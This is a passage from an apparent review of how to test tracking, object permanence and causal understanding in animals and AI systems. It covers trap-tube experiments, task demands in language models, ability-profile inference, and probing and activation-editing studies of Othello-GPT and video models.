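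However, both ends work when the trap is harmless, so an animal loses nothing by keeping its old habit. Pushing from the end farther from the reward is slightly better, because the reward then has less distance to travel. Ten university students who pushed chocolates out of similar tubes also chose the far end in 36 of 40 trials when the trap was harmless and the chocolate was off-centre. They clearly understood traps, since they avoided a working one whenever they could. When the chocolate was exactly in the middle, they used each end half of the time, so they seem to have chosen the far end because of the distance. In a related puzzle with two rakes, most of another 19 students avoided the side with a harmless hole and explained that they were playing safe.

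The opposite result, choosing at random with the inverted tube, wouldn't settle the question either. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) points out that an animal might do this because it had learned to respond to one very specific sight, which is no longer there.

### Making the shortcut fail

A more informative test is to move the trap towards one end and put the reward between the trap and the middle of the tube. Pushing from the far end then sends the reward into the trap. The one capuchin that had solved the original task kept pushing from the far end and got only 20% of these trials right. Two chimpanzees did much better, and *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) took this as evidence against the distance rule. But both chimpanzees made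 a mistake in their first two trials, so they may have quickly learned a new rule. The safest evidence comes from choices the animal makes before it gets any feedback on the new task.

Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, tested rooks with two holes in each tube. A *sealed* hole has a base that traps the food. A *covered* hole has a lid that the food slides over, towards the end of the tube. An *open* hole lets the food drop through to the bird. The rook pulls the food towards one hole or the other:

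| Tube | Holes | Change to the tube | Correct hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sealed and covered | None | Covered |
| B | Sealed and open | None | Open |
| C | Covered and open | Plugs block both ends | Open |
| D | Covered and open | The tube rests on the shelf, so nothing can drop out | Covered |

A rook can solve tubes A and B by avoiding the sealed hole, but that rule doesn't help with C or D. Those two tubes have the same pair of holes but require opposite choices, so a rook that always prefers one kind of hole will always succeed on one tube and always fail on the other.

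Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the sealed hole, and they immediately transferred what they had learned between tubes A and B. They then had 20 trials on each of tubes C and D. Six did no better than chance on either tube, but one solved both. A guessing bird would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so the successful rook is unlikely to have passed both by luck. Even so, the researchers considered her result only suggestive, because she might have found an abstract rule without understanding the forces involved. When Seed and her co-workers later gave eight chimpanzees a similar puzzle, one also passed both harder versions.

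The same method works for AI systems. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has learned to avoid puddles, which give it a shock because a live cable runs through them. An evaluator can offer it two routes, one through a puddle with its power visibly off and one over dry metal that touches a live cable. An agent that only avoids water will take the metal route and get a shock, while one that has learned what causes the shocks will go through the puddle. The evaluator also needs trials in which the puddle is live and the metal is safe, or an agent that always chooses puddles would pass. Just switching off the power and watching whether the agent still walks round a puddle would repeat the mistake of the inverted tube, because a detour takes almost no effort.

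An evaluator can also test the shortcut by itself. Seed and colleagues describe an experiment in which apes chose between two strings tied to food, one of them cut in the middle. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learned to pull the whole string. The researchers then covered the strings with a lid and stuck a whole string and a cut one on it, directly above the real ones. The visual cue was nearly the same and just as reliable, but no ape learned to use it in 100 trials. The apes had evidently relied on more than the sight of a gap. If an AI system learned both versions equally fast, its success with the real strings would be weak evidence that it understood how strings work.

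Passing a transfer test rules out only the shortcuts that the evaluator thought of. Povinelli and Henley (2020) object more broadly that researchers assume a new task is similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough to require higher-order reasoning, but have no principled way to strike that balance. The objection is weaker when the evaluator can predict exactly which choice a particular shortcut would produce, as with tubes C and D. A system that chooses differently isn't using that shortcut, though it may be using another.

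There are also levels of understanding between a shortcut and a full grasp of the cause. Taylor (2020) discusses New Caledonian crows that had learned to avoid the hole in a trap tube but failed when a tube had two holes, only one of which had a base. They seem to have known that holes make food disappear, but not that the food disappears because it falls.

### When a capable system fails

Chimpanzees' failures with traps depended heavily on the equipment. In one study described by Seed and colleagues, chimpanzees that had to choose between two rakes already in position performed at chance over their first ten trials. When they had a single rake to place themselves, 80% chose the correct side on their first attempt. In the later experiment, eight chimpanzees moved the food with their fingers, and all of them learned to avoid the trap.

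Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines. They can give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers added a simulated retina to the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them started to look doglike to people too. Researchers can also give people the machine's limitations. Some classifiers, which have to pick from a fixed list of labels, label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People who had to pick from such a list chose the same labels as the machines more often than they would have by chance.

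A fair comparison between people and neural networks sometimes requires different test materials for each. People can recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. When researchers tested networks on pieces chosen to suit people, the networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. When the pieces were chosen to suit the networks, their accuracy dropped sharply too.

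A failure that persists after such allowances is stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Firestone gives the example of nine image networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The test used simple images and allowed only two answers, so the task itself is unlikely to explain the failure.

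Even so, the result applies only to those networks, because showing that several networks fail without a mechanism doesn't prove that every network needs it. Some researchers had suggested that tasks like these require feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that such connections might not be necessary.

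### Task demands in language models

A *task demand* is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, for example, putting the same sums in a story adds a demand for reading comprehension, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Removing a task demand doesn't necessarily make the test more lenient.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. They used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested each ability in two ways:

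| Ability | Higher demand | Lower demand |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Choose from given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Continue the passage directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Answer a question about which of two is correct | Give the correct one a higher probability |

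For the tests scored by accuracy, they measured the *demand gap* in log odds, where p is the share of correct answers:

gap = ln[p/(1 − p)] with low demands − ln[p/(1 − p)] with high demands

Suppose a small model scores 60% when it chooses an answer and 20% when it writes one, while a large model scores 90% and 80%. The gaps in log-odds are 1.79 and 0.81, so having to write the answer hurts the small model's performance more. Hu and Frank found that the gap shrank significantly with size for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the tempting answers. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size. They also tested digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of a single model's training, and found that the low-demand versions revealed both abilities earlier.

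Guessing may explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that can't solve a pattern will sometimes choose the right answer from a list but will almost never write it, so there can be a large gap between its scores on the two tasks even if it has no hidden ability. The comparisons for grammar and word prediction don't have this problem, because both grammar tests involve two options and the word test measures the probability the model assigns to the right word.

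These models are small by current standards, but much stronger ones can also be sensitive to how a test is run, as GPT-6 Astra was on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only notes. Four kinds of demand are especially common in tests of tracking and causal inference:

| Demand | How to remove it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Let the system name a place instead of going there | A short list of places makes guessing easier |
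| Reading images | Describe the scene in text | The description may reveal where the hidden object is |
| Output format | Accept any wording, or offer a choice | The options may suggest a cause the system hadn't considered |
| Memory length | Show a log of earlier events | In a tracking test, the log may do the tracking |

A demand that is incidental in one test can be the ability under study in another. Giving a system a log of its past experiments makes a blicket test a purer measure of inference, but a log of a hidden ball's every position would make a tracking test pointless, because the system would no longer have to track the ball. It's best to remove one demand at a time, since an evaluator who changes all four at once won't know which one mattered.

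### What a double dissociation shows

A system that does well at tracking and badly at causal inference may simply have had an easier tracking test. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients who have brain damage, and their standard solution is to look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient fails test 1 and passes test 2 while another does the reverse. Here is an invented example with two AI systems, in percent:

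| | Tracking | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 55 |
| System Y | 60 | 85 |

A single ability that always raises both scores can't explain the table, however hard or easy the two tests are. X's higher tracking score would mean that X had more of the ability than Y, but Y's higher causal score would mean the opposite. This argument works only if both differences are larger than the margin of error.

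Evaluators have to compare different systems on the same test. If system X scored 90% on tracking and 80% on causal inference, and system Y scored 40% and 50%, each would do better on a different test. But X would score higher than Y on both, so one general ability could explain all four scores.

A double dissociation between a tracking test and a causal test shows that the two don't measure a single ability, so a score on one can't replace a score on the other. It doesn't show that the difference is between tracking and causal understanding. If one system is a video model, the other is a language model, and only the tracking test uses video, the pattern may just reflect which system can process each test's input. Both tests should therefore use the same format, and each system should pass a control version of each test that leaves out the hidden object or the unknown cause.

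A double dissociation also does not show that a system has separate parts for the two abilities. A network could use many of the same components for both, and differences in training could still favour one over the other. The lack of a double dissociation is equally inconclusive, because larger models tend to improve at many things at once, so distinct abilities rise and fall together.

Of the two models of the robot that follows a moving person, the one that predicted recorded outcomes slightly better was worse at ranking new actions. However, neither test isolated tracking.

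### Inferring a profile of abilities

Double dissociations require at least two systems with suitably different weaknesses. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes a method that can be applied to a single system. It uses a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that links the features of each task, such as the distance to a reward, to the abilities the task requires. The evaluator uses this model to infer the system's *cognitive profile* (its abilities, biases and reliability) from its record of passes and failures.

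The researchers first applied this to 68 agents from a competition held in the Animal-AI Environment, using 69 simple tasks. They gave each agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a bias towards left or right, and a level of noise. In outline, the layout is:

- navigation performance = logistic(navigation ability − difficulty of the route + effect of the bias)
- visual performance = logistic(visual ability − smallness of the reward)
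- chance of success = navigation performance × visual performance, adjusted for noise

The logistic function turns a margin into a probability. A margin of 0, where ability matches difficulty, gives 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. The probabilities for steering and vision are multiplied because the agent must both see the reward and reach it. If a reward is easy to reach but barely visible, the margins might be 2 for steering and 0 for vision, and the chance of success 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. A large reward that is hard to reach could give the same 0.44. An evaluator therefore can't tell from one failure which ability is weak, but if failures become more common as rewards shrink at a constant distance, that suggests weak vision.

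A computer searches for the profiles that best explain an agent's whole record and reports a range for each ability. An agent called Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks and failed more often as rewards got smaller and farther away. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale up to 5.3, and its estimated visual ability was 0.92 ± 0.44 on a scale up to 1.9. These ranges are wide, as expected with only 69 results. The researchers also held back a fifth of the tasks to test the profiles. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the profiles predicted the missing results better than an agent's average score did.

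Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a harder test on object permanence. One team invented 30 agents with specified ability profiles and simulated their results. The other team had to recover the profiles without seeing them. It used a layout that added memory, object permanence, and the ability to handle ramps, platforms and lava. In this layout, object permanence becomes harder as an object stays hidden longer and has more possible hiding places.

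The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at spotting agents that had object permanence but failed because of one other weakness, a kind of failure that an average score hides. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error for object permanence was 0.28 over all 30 agents and 0.13 over the 13 agents built only from features in the layout. The larger error is barely better than the 0.29 or so that an evaluator would get by always answering 0.5 if the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale.

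One such error involved an agent that had robust object permanence in the cup tasks but passed only 10% of the others. The analysis gave the wrong result, that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, because the layout didn't include the type of task and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. Adding cup tasks with platforms would have fixed this, but more results from the same tasks wouldn't have.

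The layout also failed to detect the "fraudsters", such as agents that go to where they last saw the reward. An evaluator could add that habit to the layout as a bias, but the data would distinguish it from object permanence only if some tasks moved the reward after hiding it. A layout for tracking and causal inference would need similarly varied tasks. Hiding times and unknown rules would have to vary independently, as in the two-by-two design, and each known shortcut would have to give the wrong answer on some tasks.

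## Looking inside the model for state and causal structure

Evaluators infer an ability profile from passes and failures. If they can inspect the network, they can also use its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, as evidence. If an agent goes to the wrong cup while its activations record the right one, it tracked the ball but made an error at a later step.

### Training a probe

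A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a property of the world from a model's activations. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a video model keeps track of which of three cups hides a ball. The evaluator would:

1. show the model several thousand clips of cups changing places, and save the activations at one layer at the end of each clip
2. label each set of activations with the cup that really holds the ball, which the simulator knows
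3. train the probe on most of the clips to predict the label from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged
4. measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining clips

The simplest probe is linear. It computes the cups' scores as Ah + b, where h is the list of activations and A and b are learned weights, then picks the cup with the highest score. A more powerful probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer.

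If the probe is right 95% of the time and guessing would give 33%, the layer contains information about where the ball is. But the probe is also trained, so if the activations only encoded the swaps, a powerful probe could learn to compute the ball's position from them even though the model never did.

### Checking how much of the work the probe did

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem with parts of speech. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these invented tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy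 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

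A control task can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Random tags depend on the word's identity, which the activations carry, so not all of the control accuracy comes from the probe.

The control also has to account for the shortcut in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which intermediate states from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat this control. In the cup example, the ball's first position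 may help predict its last, so the evaluator should shuffle labels only among clips that start with the ball under the same cup.

Training the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input gives two further useful comparisons for any test of world state.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probing experiments use the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

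In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and co-workers introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Over 99% of the moves it makes are legal. Li's team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Probes with a hidden layer worked better than linear ones.

They then made *activation edits*, changing the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on that board. Some of the altered boards can't occur in any legal game, so the model can't have memorised the right moves for them.

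A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well if it is trained on different labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Converting this to black or white means combining it with whose turn it is, which a single weighted sum can't do. With the new labels, the researchers could control the model's moves by adding a vector to its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

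None of this explains how the network updates the board. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many local rules instead of one general procedure. For example, if the opponent has just played C3 when D3 is mine and E3 is the opponent's, a rule might mark D3 as the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow such rules.

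A patchwork of local rules can be a good model. Local rules for every line on the board would together amount to Othello's rules for flipping discs, and the model trained on synthetic games was nearly perfect on Vafa and colleagues' measures of compression and distinction. But a patchwork may lack some rules, and a missing rule causes errors only in positions that need it.

### Decoded, used, and updated by the right rule

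These experiments support claims of different strength:

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be decoded | A probe beats its controls | The probe reads the board |
| The model uses the property | Editing it changes the output as a change in the world would | The model's moves fit the edited board |
| The model updates it by the right rule | After an edit, later states also develop correctly | The next move flips the discs that it should flip on the edited board |

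Li and colleagues call edits an important check on a probe. An internal representation can pass the probe test and still fail the edit test, and *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that representations become readable before they become causal.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, produced a clear gap between the two tests by changing the rules of Othello. They trained the same kind of transformer on four versions of the game, edited the colour of one disc, and measured whether the model's next prediction fitted the edited board or the original:

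Edit Index = (distance from original − distance from edited) / (distance from original + distance from edited)

The index runs from −1, a perfect match with the original, to +1, a perfect match with the edited board. In the "loose" versions, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. The decoding scores give the share of a simple guesser's errors that a linear probe avoids:

| Rules | Decoding from raw moves | Decoding from the model | Edit Index |
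|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Loose placement | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Loose placement, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In the standard game, the prediction after the edit was about ten times closer to the right answer for the edited board than to the answer for the original. In the last version, the probe was perfectly accurate, but the edit had almost no effect. Discs never flip in that version, so every game fills the same checkerboard and a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe can therefore read the colours perfectly even from an untrained network, and the trained network never needs to represent colour separately from position.

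A failed edit doesn't prove that the model lacks the state, because the evaluator may have edited along the wrong direction. In a second environment, Rayworld, the model receives two moving discs only as a strip of 128 brightness values. A linear probe could read the discs' positions and velocities fairly well (R² of 0.87), but edits along the probe's directions failed, with an index of −0.10. The researchers then trained a network to turn a description of the discs into a full set of activations. Writing those activations into the model worked much better, with an index of +0.59. They suspect that the model shifts recent frames and refines them into a picture of the next one, without computing where the discs are in space.

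Brodjian and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a model needs only the smallest summary of the past that gives the best possible predictions, and that this summary may leave out much of the true state. They tested this on a version of Rayworld with eight rays by rendering each frame from a new viewpoint, which the model didn't know in advance. The model's activations then had to support predictions from every possible viewpoint, and the index for edits along the linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

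All of these scores measure a single step, so they provide little evidence about the third claim. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an edit to set off the whole intended sequence of events and to do so better than random edits or edits aimed at the wrong target.

### Where V-JEPA 2 loses a hidden ball

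In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar tested object permanence by examining the internals of a video model. The main model they studied, V-JEPA 2, has an *encoder*, which turns patches of video into lists of numbers, and a *predictor*, which estimates those lists for hidden patches. If the model predicts a ball in a hidden region, the predictor's estimate for that region should resemble the encoder's output when a ball is there.

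The researchers rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Partway through, the ball either carries on or vanishes, and nothing else differs between the two versions. From that moment they hid the strip along which the ball would travel and let the predictor fill it in. They then compared its estimate with the encoder's output for each version:

e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between "present" and "absent"

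If the estimate is 10 units from the version without the ball and 9 from the version with it, and the versions are 5 units apart, e is 0.2. A positive value means the estimate is closer to the version with the ball. The researchers repeated this every 0.27 seconds and counted how many of the 60 scenes had a positive e.

In one control, they never drew a ball at all, which shows how often the method finds a ball by mistake. They also scored an imaginary model that just copies its last view of the ball. These are the percentages of scenes that came out as "present" for the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models:

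| Seconds since the ball was visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| No ball drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| No ball drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |

The moving ball counts as absent within about 0.3 seconds. The same was true for the other two models, so a larger model didn't help. The stationary ball lasts longer, but after the first half-second the model does clearly worse than a model that repeats its last observation.

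The ball disappears from the model less suddenly than the drop from 92% to zero suggests. The average value of e fell only from +0.014 to −0.030, and with no ball drawn it was −0.094. Some trace of the ball therefore remained throughout the test, which lasted about 3.5 seconds, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison.

The result also depends on how much of the surroundings the model receives. In training, V-JEPA 2 receives only about a tenth of each clip, but in this test it received everything except the strip. When the researchers also hid 90% of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

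To find out which part of the model was failing, Xie and Alanwar closed a box over the ball and opened it later. A linear probe on the encoder always detected whether a ball was visible. With the box closed, a probe on the encoder's output identified the contents with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so it can do this without carrying a memory forward. The predictor has access to the same clip, but when the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's estimate, the probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for half a second, and in none after longer delays.

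A new probe trained on the predictor's output still distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from scenes without one, with 99% to 100% accuracy. The ball is therefore decodable only in the weakest sense, because the scene's history has somewhat affected the predictor's estimate, but the estimate doesn't look like one of a place with a ball in it. An evaluator who had trained only the new probe would have reported near-perfect object permanence.

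### Better benchmark scores without the missing ability

The researchers next tried to teach the predictor that objects stay in boxes. After 3,000 training steps on simple animations, it predicted in every scene that the ball would be there when the box opened, even after almost three seconds. Its accuracy on IntPhys, which measures surprise at impossible events, rose from 84.2% to 93.3%.

The obvious conclusion would be that learning about boxes improved the score. The researchers checked by training other copies on similar animations without the box lessons. In one version objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in each frame:

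| Extra training | IntPhys accuracy | Expects a hidden moving ball after 1.07 s | Expects a ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Box lessons | 93.3% | Not reported | 100% |
| Normal motion | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

The model that never saw anything move scored about as well on IntPhys as the one trained on normal motion, although it usually lost track of a moving ball. Training on animations in which no object stayed in place still produced about half of the improvement. Much of that half may come from adapting to simple computer graphics.

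The opposite combination also occurred. The researchers trained two copies of the model, including the encoder, on clips of real hands closing over a coin edited into the video. On eight new clips, both copies predicted that the coin would be there when the hand reopened, unless it had been taken out first or had never been there. Yet their IntPhys accuracy was 27% and 31%, well below chance.

The predictor may have learned a habit from the box training rather than an understanding of containers. In a separate test, the researchers hid a moving ball and then showed the model an empty strip at the end of the clip. The predictor with box training still mostly placed the ball in the strip for the first 1.6 seconds.

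Cosmos, which predicts video piece by piece, loses track of carried objects as V-JEPA 2 does. It tracked a ball in a stationary box for over two seconds but not one in a moving box. It seemed to track the ball in the moving box when the comparison was with a box that had never held a ball, but not when the comparison was with a ball that had left the frame as the box closed. Cosmos therefore predicted a ball somewhere in the scene but not in the box.

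Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that all the main tests use one style of animation, which the box lessons also used. They didn't test a model with a built-in memory, which would have shown what a good score looks like, or run the paired test on real footage of hidden objects. They also couldn't reproduce published IntPhys scores under the usual scoring rule, and the ranking of their trained models depends on the rule. It is still unknown why the original predictor drops the ball from its predictions.

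### Physical quantities inside video generators

Other studies from 2026 had more favourable results. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards, from a real clip to random noise, and recorded the activations. Linear probes on these activations could distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. Accuracy averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel was 81% for the generator Wan and 71% for a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance. On the harder IntPhys 2, every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

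Esmati and colleagues claim in their subtitle that such models "know more than they show", but they didn't test whether the same generators break the same laws in their output, and they rely on other studies for that. In the YoCausal test, a Wan model of the same size gave the reversed version of a clip a higher probability than the original more than half of the time, which is independent evidence of the mismatch.

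The researchers' edits show why evaluators need to test separately whether information can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it. They added noise to one layer of a video generator at a time and measured how much less plausible the resulting video became. In Wan, plausibility fell most with noise around layers 3 to 5, but the probes worked best at layer 22. However, the researchers judged plausibility with the same kind of probe, so any shortcut the probe relies on would affect both results.

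Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for specific quantities in three generators. They rendered 200 videos each of rolling, colliding and flying balls, added noise, and trained linear probes on the activations around the ball. The strength of gravity varied between videos, so no single frame revealed it:

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
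|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball (R²) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gravity, read from the activations (R²) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, read from the input (R²) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Left-rolling balls sent right by an activation edit | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Left-rolling balls sent right by the text prompt | 30% | 2% | 4% |

The generators combine information from many frames and put it in a form that a simple probe can read, which is a substantial achievement. Kneifl and colleagues describe them as adding information that their input lacks, but activations computed from an input can't contain more information about the video than the input does.

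The edits are good evidence that the generators use the ball's direction. The same edit in reverse sent no balls to the right, and the researchers compared each video with an unedited one that started from the same noise. But they couldn't steer other quantities this way, and they showed only that a probe can read gravity. They also note that their probes read physical states and don't test whether the model applies the laws that connect them.

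In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied encoders that don't generate video, including V-JEPA 2's. About a third of the way through the network, a probe's accuracy at spotting impossible clips jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. The direction of a moving ball became readable at the same depth.

The encoder's representations of the ball's direction and of whether its path was possible overlapped hardly more than random ones would. If the encoder worked like a physics engine, it would use the direction to judge whether the path was possible. Direction was also spread over 40 to 50 components. Editing one of them left the direction more than 80 degrees off target, while editing all of them brought the error below half a degree. The researchers measured this error by applying a probe to the edited activations, so it shows that they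 could rewrite the direction but not that the model would act on it.

These findings are compatible with the lost ball in V-JEPA 2 because the tasks differ. In most of the probing experiments, the network receives the whole event, sometimes under noise, and the probe tests the network's representation of it. The V-JEPA 2 predictor has to predict something the video no longer shows. A model can therefore be good at recognising that a clip is impossible but bad at generating a possible version of it.

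### The search for causal structure

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually use "causal" to describe causes within the network. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), for example, intervenes on the model's activations. An edit that changes a ball's direction shows that certain activations cause the output, but not that the model represents what causes balls to change direction.

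An internal record of what causes what would be evidence of causal knowledge. For the lamp and sensor that always switch on together, a model with this knowledge should contain a representation that differs depending on whether the lamp drives the sensor or the sensor drives the lamp. Editing that representation should reverse the model's prediction about what happens when someone cuts the sensor's power, without changing its predictions about ordinary button presses.

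None of the experiments described here has done this, and they provide much more evidence about state than about causal structure. The closest result comes from *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), in which a language model reads a long sequence that follows the links of a hidden graph, either a grid or a ring. Copying activations from one run into another changed which items the model expected next. In the last few layers, the copying worked even for links that the second run's prompt had never shown, so it transferred more than a list of observed pairs. Adding a single "grid minus ring" vector to a run on a ring produced about 45% of the full difference, while random vectors had almost no effect.

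A graph of what follows what is a transition structure, though, and the sequence contains no confounder. In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues' probe could read whether an agent's controls were swapped, which is a fact about causation, but again only about what the agent's own actions cause. The gravity readings come close to causal structure in another way, because gravity determines how the ball's speed changes. A direct test would raise the model's internal value for gravity and check whether the ball falls faster by the right amount.

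The Othello variants suggest where such a search is likely to fail. A network doesn't need to represent the wiring if nobody in its training data cuts the sensor's power or removes the bulb. The search would be more promising in a model trained on many lamps and sensors with different wiring, where people disconnect parts and the wiring affects what happens next.

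## What behaviour can establish about internal representation

Companies keep the networks of commercial models private, so outsiders can usually only observe what the models do. Some researchers think behaviour is enough, because they consider an ability to be just a pattern of success. Others argue that two systems could behave identically even if only one of them tracks or understands anything.

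### Abilities as patterns of success

Warrier and colleagues score agents on WorldTest by behaviour alone, partly for practical reasons. A benchmark that requires a predicted frame, a program or a causal graph suits only agents whose knowledge fits that format, and some agents' knowledge may not fit any single format. A good score shows that an agent has learned enough to do the task, whatever form its knowledge takes.

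However, an agent can succeed by coincidence. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. They propose that a model is able to do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model without a will can still try in this sense, as long as the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at that task.

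To test what a model's answer depends on, an evaluator makes some changes to the input that should alter the answer and others that should not. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. If it were instead following an instruction in the prompt to answer 57 to everything, changing the number would have no effect. In a test that asks where a ball is hidden, moving the ball to another cup should change the answer, but painting it should not.

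On this account, a model can have an ability even if it fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, because it needs to succeed only under some suitable set of conditions. The account also lets evaluators excuse failures, because they discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and to be wary if a model's outputs count as attempts on only a narrow range of questions.

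They would also say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or if he used a rule of thumb that worked on all of them. On this view, someone who relies on a shortcut that never fails still has the ability. But they acknowledge that evaluators can't always tell from behaviour which explanation of an output is best, and may then have to look inside the model.

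### Block's machine and the size of tables

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but the people who wrote the conversations would have done all the thinking.

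Block objects to the particular process this machine uses, but he doesn't claim that an intelligent system has to work as people do. Martians might behave like us but draw inferences by quite different processes, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

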